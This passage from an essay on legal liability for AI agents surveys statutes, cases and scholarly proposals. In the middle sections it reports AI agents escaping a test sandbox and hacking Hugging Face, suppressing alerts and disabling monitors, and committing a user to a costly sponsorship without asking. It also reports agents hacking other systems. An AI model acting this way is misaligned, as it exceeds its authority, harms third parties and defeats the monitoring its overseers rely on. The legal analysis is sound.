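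Article 8, an optional provision, limits the rule. Suppose the wholesaler's pricing agent offers a drug at a hundredth of its usual price and the pharmacy's agent accepts. Article 8 bars the pharmacy from relying on the offer only if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it and the pharmacy knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it.

The second condition is hard to apply when each side uses an agent, because perhaps nobody at the pharmacy saw the price. UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing a user's state of mind, possibly from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges. The Business Times describes a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case in which a faulty trading algorithm made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had intended.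 That worked because the algorithm always did exactly what its code prescribed, but a programmer's intentions are a poorer guide to an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

Attribution under the Model Law establishes that the order was the pharmacy's act, but other law decides whether the pharmacy is liable. UNCITRAL expects attribution will usually be a preliminary step in deciding liability. The text covers only the making and performance of contracts, and it does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. Article 10 sets out a broader principle that, unless other law provides otherwise, using an automated system does not excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

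### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's civil code applies a similar principle to harm of any kind. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The diagnosing agent plainly qualifies, but a fixed rule that refuses every loan applicant with a score below 600 may not, since it arguably infers nothing.

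Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". A claimant still needs grounds to sue, such as a breach of the duty of ordinary care that California law already imposed. The statute also expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Suppose the patient sues the clinic, its software vendor and the provider of the underlying model. Under AB 316, none of the three may argue in defence that the agent acted by itself. The clinic can still argue that the vendor changed the software overnight without telling anyone. The vendor can argue that the clinic fed it incomplete records, and the provider can argue that it could not have foreseen anyone using a general model for diagnosis. AB 316 does not specify which of them is liable or how liability should be divided. It supports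 the deployer view only in part, because its bar on that defence also applies to everyone else who built or altered the system.

It may also be hard to distinguish the forbidden defence from the permitted ones. A clinic that argues "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would ignore the allergy record" is giving evidence about foreseeability, but its argument is close to the forbidden claim that the agent acted on its own. Courts will have to decide how far defendants can use foreseeability arguments to revive that excuse.

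A further difficulty is that some laws punish only intentional or knowing acts. Dickinson Wright gives the example of computer-crime statutes, which generally require intentional or knowing access. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server to finish a task, the company may not have known. Treating the break-in as the company's act does not prove that the company intended it or knew about it. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which both the builders of such agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability.

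### A named person inside the organisation

One version of the deployer view requires the organisation to name a person who must answer, because a company pays a fine with its shareholders' money and the manager who chose the system may have left by then. Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, financial firms assign areas of their business to named executives. Regulators can penalise an executive if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The proposed post of "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner" would extend the idea by making one person answerable for an organisation's AI.

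Unlike the pharmacist with the cancel button, an executive answers for the arrangements rather than for single cases, and she can usually hire more pharmacists or drop a supplier. But if the organisation gives her the title but not the budget, she is in as bad a position as the pharmacist.

Making a named executive responsible in each firm also doesn't settle who answers for errors that pass between firms. If a bank refuses a loan because of a credit agency's mistaken score, the bank's executive can answer for relying on the score and the agency's executive for producing it, but both may have acted reasonably. The Mills Review acknowledged this potential gap when Britain already had such a regime.

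American share trading has a more concrete precedent, which combines a chief executive's signature with automatic checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It covers brokers that have access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. These checks happen before an order reaches the market, and no person has to look at the order.

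The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may give control of certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but keeps all its own obligations. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

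### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading volume in listed US shares, broke the rule on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, describes what happened.

Knight's router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's trading system and filled them by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order, but in 2005 Knight had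 moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

On the morning of 1 August, 212 parent orders from small investors reached the eighth server, which kept sending child orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In 45 minutes, the router's orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million. Other traders were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

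Several people had a chance to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in a holding account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

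The rule required controls that Knight lacked. For example, nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC therefore did not have to decide whether the technician, the programmers of 2005 or the staff who ignored the emails deserved most of the blame. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The signature accomplished less, since Knight's 2012 certificate did not state that the controls complied with the rule. The order called the certificate defective but named only the firm as respondent. The case also weakens the argument from incentives. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its fine, so the firm had a very strong financial reason to check its router but had not done so. A duty to pay afterwards seems insufficient unless firms must also install particular safeguards beforehand.

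Knight wrote and ran its own router, whereas the clinic rents its model. The rule is still a useful precedent, because a broker can reject an order for a million shares from an account that usually buys a hundred without understanding the customer's trading program. A clinic could likewise keep a check that its vendor cannot alter, to block excessive doses and duplicate prescriptions, though this check would miss a normal dose of the wrong drug.

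### When the contract sends the bill to the customer

Deployers object that they must answer for things they can neither see nor change. Recent contracts strengthen this objection. Under Meta's new Commercial Terms, effective 30 October 2026, business customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of its AI features, as the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports. The article observes that the customer has the least visibility into how the model behaves, while Meta builds and controls it. Meta's separate terms for business AI also require customers to indemnify the company, covering its losses and legal fees if their use of an agent leads to a claim. The terms exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and several other kinds of loss, as far as the law permits.

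If a shop's WhatsApp agent invents a refund policy, the facts are much the same as in *Moffatt*, but the shop could owe more. It may have to compensate the customer and, if the customer also pursues Meta, pay for Meta's defence. The shop cannot negotiate these terms, since Meta treats continued business use of its products as acceptance.

Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November 2026, after lawyers questioned the original wording. The new terms narrow the claims that businesses give up to those arising from their "Business Agent", a chatbot specific to the business. One lawyer told Digiday that a customer could still sue for money, even if that was "not entirely practical".

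Negotiated contracts have similar gaps. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, on practice in the UK, reports that suppliers usually refuse to guarantee the accuracy of an agent's output and instead promise reasonable care or good industry practice. A deployer that wants its money back must then show that the supplier developed the agent carelessly, not just that the agent made a mistake.

Banks have applied the same reasoning to individual customers. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction that a customer's AI agent initiates as authorised by the customer, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, adds that this holds even when the agent exceeds its instructions, and that a customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof of doing so. It also says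 such disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank's similar terms do not cover the bank's own AI tools.

The banks have a point, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. But the case for deployer responsibility depends on what organisations can do that individuals can't. A clinic can test an agent on hundreds of old cases and spread the cost of mistakes over thousands of patients. Someone who asks an assistant to pay her gas bill can do neither, so "whoever uses it answers for it" is a much harsher rule for her.

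For organisations, the main reply is that these contracts bind only the companies that accepted them. The Mondaq article on agency makes the same point about consumers and regulators. A term in the clinic's contract with its vendor cannot take away the patient's claim against the clinic. It determines which company bears the cost, whereas the deployer view is mainly about who must answer to the patient. If the clinic pays her and then recovers the money from the vendor, it has still answered for the result.

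A deployer can find out whether a model works without seeing inside it. Air Canada could have typed Moffatt's question into its own chatbot and compared the reply with its policy page. A deployer can also limit what an agent may do, choose a supplier that shares its test results, and insist on an indemnity in its favour. It can insure against the remaining risk, although the insurer must estimate how often the agent will fail, and the provider may have the best information about that.

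These options are realistic for a hospital group or an airline, which can switch providers or pay lawyers to negotiate. They are much less realistic for a shop whose customers all use WhatsApp. If the same faulty agent costs each of 1,000 shops $800, no shop has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The provider could correct the fault once for all of them, but under such terms it bears none of the $800,000 total loss.

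## The view that the makers of the systems must answer

If correcting that fault cost $100,000, no shop would pay that much to avoid an $800 loss, but a provider liable for the whole $800,000 would. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider" and saw a strong case for making it pay. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, US Senator Josh Hawley predicted that AI companies would give more attention to how they develop and train their agents if they knew they would be liable for the harm those agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

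### What the maker decides and knows

Makers also choose what their systems learn to do. If the developer of the diagnosing agent rewards it for matching the diagnoses in old medical records, the agent will learn the doctors' habitual mistakes along with their skill. The clinic can't undo that choice and probably doesn't know about it.

A maker can also detect faults that no single customer could. For example, software that screens job applicants might pass 20% of the younger ones but only 16% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect about 20 and 16 to pass, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 applicants in each group across all its customers, the maker would see about 20,000 and 16,000 pass, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. To find it, the maker would have to know or estimate the applicants' ages and compare the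 pass rates.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, gives this reasoning a fuller structure in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* explains, he divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers:

- the objective, or what the developer wants the system to optimise;
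- training and alignment, including the choice of data, architecture and feedback;
- deployment, including the intended audience, the system's permissions and its safeguards;
- the user's instructions, including attempts to manipulate the system;
- care after deployment, which means monitoring for failures and responding to them.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how the law should divide responsibility. The second question includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Suppose the developer rewarded the diagnosing agent for naming a condition but never for admitting doubt. Overconfident diagnoses were then foreseeable, and the developer could have rewarded the agent for admitting doubt as well. At the deployment layer, the clinic chose to let the agent work without a doctor. If a patient invented symptoms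 to obtain opioids, the same questions would apply at the user's layer.

Hilbert thinks everyone involved in "raising" an AI has a duty of care, not only its maker. But developers make most of the choices in the first two layers, and they set the limits for every later choice. He also argues that developers can be responsible for known kinds of failure even when they cannot predict each output, and the maker view depends heavily on that claim.

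He identifies four obstacles to enforcing such a scheme. The contributions of several companies are hard to separate, evidence is buried in opaque systems, systems change after release, and lawsuits can take years. He compares the first problem to one addressed by Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the entire bill when nobody can divide the harm. For the second, he proposes a rebuttable presumption, so that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company may have to show that it took adequate care. These are policy proposals, but they may matter more to the patient than the five layers, because she cannot find out what the developer rewarded.

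### The vendor as the employers' agent

The best-known American test case on a vendor's responsibility is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023. He said its screening system, which many employers use, had rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

The chain begins when someone applies to an employer through Workday's platform. According to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools then evaluate and rank applicants and reject some automatically. The employer picks from those who remain and may never look at the others. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests that no recruiter had read his application.

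Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Mobley had not applied for a job at Workday. But the statutes count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates, which they traditionally do themselves. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet, which a recruiter uses to sort candidates by the recruiter's own criteria. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

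Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated intentionally. The remaining theory is disparate impact, under which a screening method can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. This theory suits claims against makers because a developer can easily build a biased system without meaning to.

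In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that on 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. She let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law for applicants and jobs outside the state, because they allege that Workday took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software filters out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

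None of these rulings establishes that Workday discriminated. The company told ITPro that the claims are false, that its tools look only at job qualifications, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". With that last point, Workday is using the deployer view as a defence. If the evidence shows that customers do keep full control, the agency theory has no basis, because the employers did not delegate any decision to Workday.

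Even if the plaintiffs win, their theory covers only the company one link upstream from the employers. If Workday rented a language model from another company to read CVs, the employers would have delegated nothing to that company and might not know it existed. A finding against Workday also wouldn't excuse the employers. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court also placed the decision upstream, with the company that produced the credit score, but it did so under data protection law.

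### Statutes that reach upstream

Legislators can specify which company is responsible instead of waiting for a court to find an agency relationship. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if that component makes the whole product defective. Components include software and some digital services.

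If the prescription chain harmed a patient in an EU country, she could sue the vendor of the diagnosing agent and the company that supplied its model. If she proved that a defect in the model made the agent defective, each would be liable to her for the full damages, and they could then dispute how to split them. A contract between them could not limit what she was owed. If the clinic had only used the software, it would not be a manufacturer, and she would have to sue it under other law.

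The patient would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty proving her case, the court can presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, so a single wrong diagnosis does not prove a defect. A court might find that an agent that is right 98% of the time is safe enough. It must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for faults that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This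 approach suits rented AI much better than judging a product only as it was on the day of sale.

The Directive has two large gaps for chains. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property and lost or corrupted data, but not for purely financial losses. It therefore does not cover a refused loan, a lost refund, or a company whose server an agent has attacked. It also gives a component maker a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product. A model supplier could argue that its model worked properly and that the vendor had made the agent unsafe by connecting it to a prescribing system.

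Article 25 of the EU AI Act can move duties from the original provider to a company further down the chain. A deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would fall under the last of these rules and take on a provider's duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation.

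The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it generally has to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception makes sense for a toy chatbot whose maker never intended it for hospitals, but it would also let a provider avoid the duty by prohibiting medical use in its terms while continuing to take payments from clinics. These duties concern regulatory compliance and do not determine who compensates the patient. Like the Act's rules on oversight, they do not yet apply to high-risk systems.

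Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to naming one final accountable party in advance. Before the government authorises a self-driving vehicle for public roads, a company, such as the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, must become its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct faults or suspend the authorisation.

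The Act also protects the "user-in-charge", the person in a position to take the controls. While the car is driving itself, that person is generally not guilty of an offence for how it drives. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose the protection if they fail to take over within the time allowed after a warning. This is fairer than the position of the pharmacist who had twenty seconds to stop a drone, because the user-in-charge has to intervene only after a warning and with time to respond. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the vehicle's insurer to compensate the victim of a crash first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

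The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The scheme should work well for cars, because one company can vouch for the whole vehicle and officials can test it before it goes on the road. The prescription chain had no equivalent check before use, because four organisations connected their systems at different times and none of them applied for permission to run the whole chain.

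### When the maker is also the operator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and code. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had built the models, set their tasks and run the test, so in Hilbert's terms it had made the choices at every layer, and there was no customer to share the blame.

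OpenAI's description of the attack still leaves room for argument about who should answer for it. The company called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Dickinson Wright quotes it as blaming "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

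California sued on 16 November 2026, in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The two accounts are compatible, since an attack can be foreseeable even if the company did not direct it.

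California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state bases the nuisance claim on the argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

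The most important evidence of foreseeability is what OpenAI knew beforehand. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because not every loss of control is an attack, and only losses of control before July could have served as a warning.

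California is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, so if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. They would become serious only if the court counted violations differently, for example one for each person misled by a statement. The court orders could therefore matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

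OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any claim that the problem was unforeseeable. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

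Four nonprofits had already filed a broader lawsuit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. It alleges that agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs are asking for court orders rather than compensation.

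Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would apply federal computer crime law to such cases. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would set separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

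The test for developers is easier for a prosecutor to meet, because it would not require proof that the company actually knew. It is still more lenient than the standard Hawley says he wants. At the September hearing, he argued that AI companies should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Strict product liability does not usually excuse a manufacturer for having taken reasonable care, but the bill would excuse a developer that had reasonable safeguards.

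Courts would have to decide what safeguards are reasonable when people can no longer watch everything an agent does. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told the senators that companies already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems because detailed human supervision is often impossible. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A developer whose agents could disable its monitor would arguably not have a reasonable safeguard.

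Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed it. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. The bill deals with hacking, so it would cover an agent that broke into a pharmacy's server but not one that prescribed the wrong drug.

### Whether a maker can foresee the chain

The hardest objection to the maker view is that a company that rents out a general model may have thousands of customers, each of which can connect the model to systems the company has never heard of. It seems unfair to make the company answer for a chain it did not design and could not have imagined. The OpenAI litigation does not address this objection, because OpenAI chose the environment in which its agents ran.

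In American law, the component-parts doctrine covers ordinary manufacturers in this position. In the version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in fitting the part into the finished product and this made the product defective. Otherwise, the company that built the finished product is responsible for its design. If a factory puts a good motor into a saw without a blade guard, the motor's maker owes the injured carpenter nothing.

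The doctrine assumes that someone chose the part in advance and could test the combination. That is roughly true of the vendor that built the diagnosing agent from a rented model, but much less true when the pharmacy's agent finds a wholesaler's agent on the day a drug runs out. No engineer selected the wholesaler's agent, and no supplier could have participated in a design that did not exist until the agents connected. A court might treat the pharmacy as the assembler because its agent made the choice, but nobody there would have had the chance to test the result.

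The doctrine also assumes that a parts supplier loses sight of its product after selling it. A model provider can keep track of its product because it runs the model on its own servers. It can change the model overnight and cut off a customer. It could also ask what each customer intends to do with the model, and a provider that chose not to ask has a weaker claim to ignorance than a motor factory does.

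Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give a more general reply in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact accident need not be, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk instead of an excuse. They have a stake in this, since they are proposing their own legal and technical system for controlling agents, but the principle is old. Among other cases, they cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

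This argument is persuasive when applied to the prescription chain. The provider may not know about the pharmacy or the drone, but it knows that its model sometimes gives confident wrong answers and that people ask such models medical questions. Hilbert similarly argues that when a chatbot is marketed for health advice, its intended use helps show that dangerous misinformation was foreseeable.

The result depends, however, on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a ship's crew spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. On the evidence in that case, the ship's charterers could reasonably have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn, so they were not liable for the fire. A provider can foresee almost everything that happens downstream if "harm from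 a wrong answer" counts as one kind of harm, but very little if the description must include a pharmacy agent that mistakes a tentative diagnosis for a confirmed one.

A model might correctly list, in alphabetical order, five conditions that would explain a patient's symptoms, and the clinic's software might then take the first as the diagnosis and order a drug for it. The model's provider could perhaps have guessed that some customer would be this careless. But the model gave a good answer, and it is hard to name a change that would have prevented the harm without making the model less useful to everyone else. The provider is therefore excused under Hilbert's question about reasonable alternatives, even if the harm was foreseeable. The clinic's software vendor is a much better candidate to answer for it.

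Blycha and colleagues direct the reply about kinds of harm mainly at the organisations that deploy agents, rather than at the makers. They argue that published incidents have put these organisations on notice that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible things. A clinic that knows about those incidents can foresee a wrong prescription about as well as the company that trained the model.

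## The view that responsibility should be divided along the chain

The fourth view is that every company that contributed to the harm should bear part of the responsibility, according to what it knew and could control. A GovTech Singapore executive, writing in The Business Times about the companies behind an AI agent, gave the reason: "Each controls a slice, none controls all of it." If the clinic and the company that trained its model could both have foreseen a wrong prescription, holding only one of them responsible would excuse the other.

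The view is strongest when the harm comes from the way systems interact. Suppose the clinic's agent prescribes 30 mg of a drug a day, split into three doses, and sends the pharmacy only the number 30. The pharmacy's agent reads this as the size of each dose, so the patient takes 90 mg a day. Each agent followed its own rules correctly. The clinic could have insisted on a clearer format, the pharmacy could have queried the number, and the vendor that built the clinic's agent could have made it label every dose. Blaming only one of them would misrepresent what happened and weaken the others' incentives to prevent it. A pharmacy that was never held liable for such mistakes, for example, would have less reason to add a check that rejects unlabelled doses.

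### How a loss of $100,000 is shared

Courts dealt with harm caused by several wrongdoers long before AI. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already has rules for such cases, and that debates about AI have largely neglected these rules.

Suppose the overdose costs the patient $100,000, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the pharmacy and 20% on the clinic. Under proportionate liability, each company owes her only its own share, so she has to recover $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 separately. Under joint and several liability, each company owes her the full amount, although she cannot collect more than $100,000 in total. She can sue only the pharmacy, which can then recover $50,000 from the vendor and $20,000 from the clinic through a claim for contribution. Without that claim, the pharmacy would bear the whole loss just because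 the patient happened to sue it.

If all three companies can pay, they end up paying the same amounts under either rule. The results differ if the vendor is a start-up that has gone bankrupt and can pay nothing:

| Rule | Patient receives | Vendor pays | Pharmacy pays | Clinic pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all solvent | $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Proportionate, vendor bankrupt | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
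| Joint and several, vendor bankrupt, patient sues pharmacy | $100,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| The same, but the court spreads the vendor's share | $100,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

In the last row, the pharmacy and the clinic split the missing $50,000 in the ratio of their own shares, 30 to 20.

California law falls between the two rules. It makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but only proportionately liable for pain and suffering. If the patient had $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 in pain and suffering, she could collect the full $60,000 from either solvent company. She could also collect $12,000 from the pharmacy and $8,000 from the clinic for pain and suffering, bringing her total to $80,000.

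The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a company in the chain cannot pay. Joint and several liability seems fairer to the patient, who had no say in which companies the clinic dealt with, but it can be harsh on the other defendants. A rich model provider with 5% of the fault might have to pay the shares of several bankrupt start-ups. Many American states have limited the rule for this kind of reason, for example by applying it only to defendants above a certain share of the fault. The clinic could at least have asked whether its vendor was insured, but the pharmacy did not choose the vendor and may never have heard of it.

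### Yao's test and the Davos sponsorship

The percentages in that example are only assumptions, and a real court would need some basis for them. Yao's proposal is to ask where the course of events left the task that the person had authorised, and who had a duty to prevent that. The court would examine the particular step that did the harm and use the agent's log to answer four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
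- Does a series of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
- Was the step high-risk, for example irreversible or legally significant, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

Yao applies the test to Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny technology start-up in San Francisco. The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reports that one evening in January 2026 he asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. Overnight, according to Yao, the agent contacted several people involved with the forum and negotiated with one of them, a Swiss businessman. By the time Heyneman woke, it had committed him to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually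 paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

The answer to the first two questions is yes, because Heyneman had set a goal and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into Davos. The third depends on the permissions he had given the agent. On the fourth, the agent made a large financial commitment without asking him.

Yao compares an agent that pursues the right goal by unauthorised means to an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for how the contractor achieves it. On this analogy, Heyneman should not automatically bear the loss. The developer, the maker of the agent's tools or the deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear a share if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

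Heyneman would owe nothing if the agent had instead spent the night mining cryptocurrency on his computer, because that would have no connection to Davos. Yao compares such behaviour to an employee's "frolic", the traditional legal term for abandoning the employer's business to do something else. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

Responsibility is divided differently when a person acts on an agent's advice, as when a doctor signs a diagnosis the agent proposed. The developer bears more of it if the software presented a guess as an established fact, and the doctor bears more if they ignored a clear warning that the diagnosis needed checking.

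The test is useful because it focuses on things a developer can change, such as a spending cap. But it works better for dividing a loss between Heyneman and the companies behind the agent than for deciding whether the Swiss organisers could hold him to the deal. They had negotiated with something that appeared to represent him. Under a rule like the UN's Model Law, which attributes an automated system's acts to its user, the sponsorship might count as his own act. He would then owe the organisers 24,000 francs and have to recover it from the developer. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet compared the framework with how courts decide such cases.

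### A presumption against the coordinating agent's developer

Each of Yao's examples involves one agent, but the pharmacy's agent may call on others. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls a third from company Z. No person chose the combination, and any harm may come from how the three interact. California's AB 316 stops the companies from blaming the AI but does not divide liability among them.

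Srinivasan wants legislators to fill that gap and lists three options without choosing among them: joint and several liability, proportionate fault, and a rebuttable presumption that primary responsibility lies with the developer of the orchestrating agent, which divides up the task and hands out the parts.

Under the presumption, the court would treat this developer as responsible unless it proved otherwise. Suppose the prescribed drug is out of stock, and the pharmacy's agent asks a wholesaler's agent for a substitute. The substitute contains penicillin, to which the patient is allergic. The developer of the pharmacy's agent would be held responsible unless it could produce a record showing that its agent had reported the allergy and the wholesaler's agent had ignored it. The presumption therefore matters most when evidence is missing, which is also when the patient most needs help.

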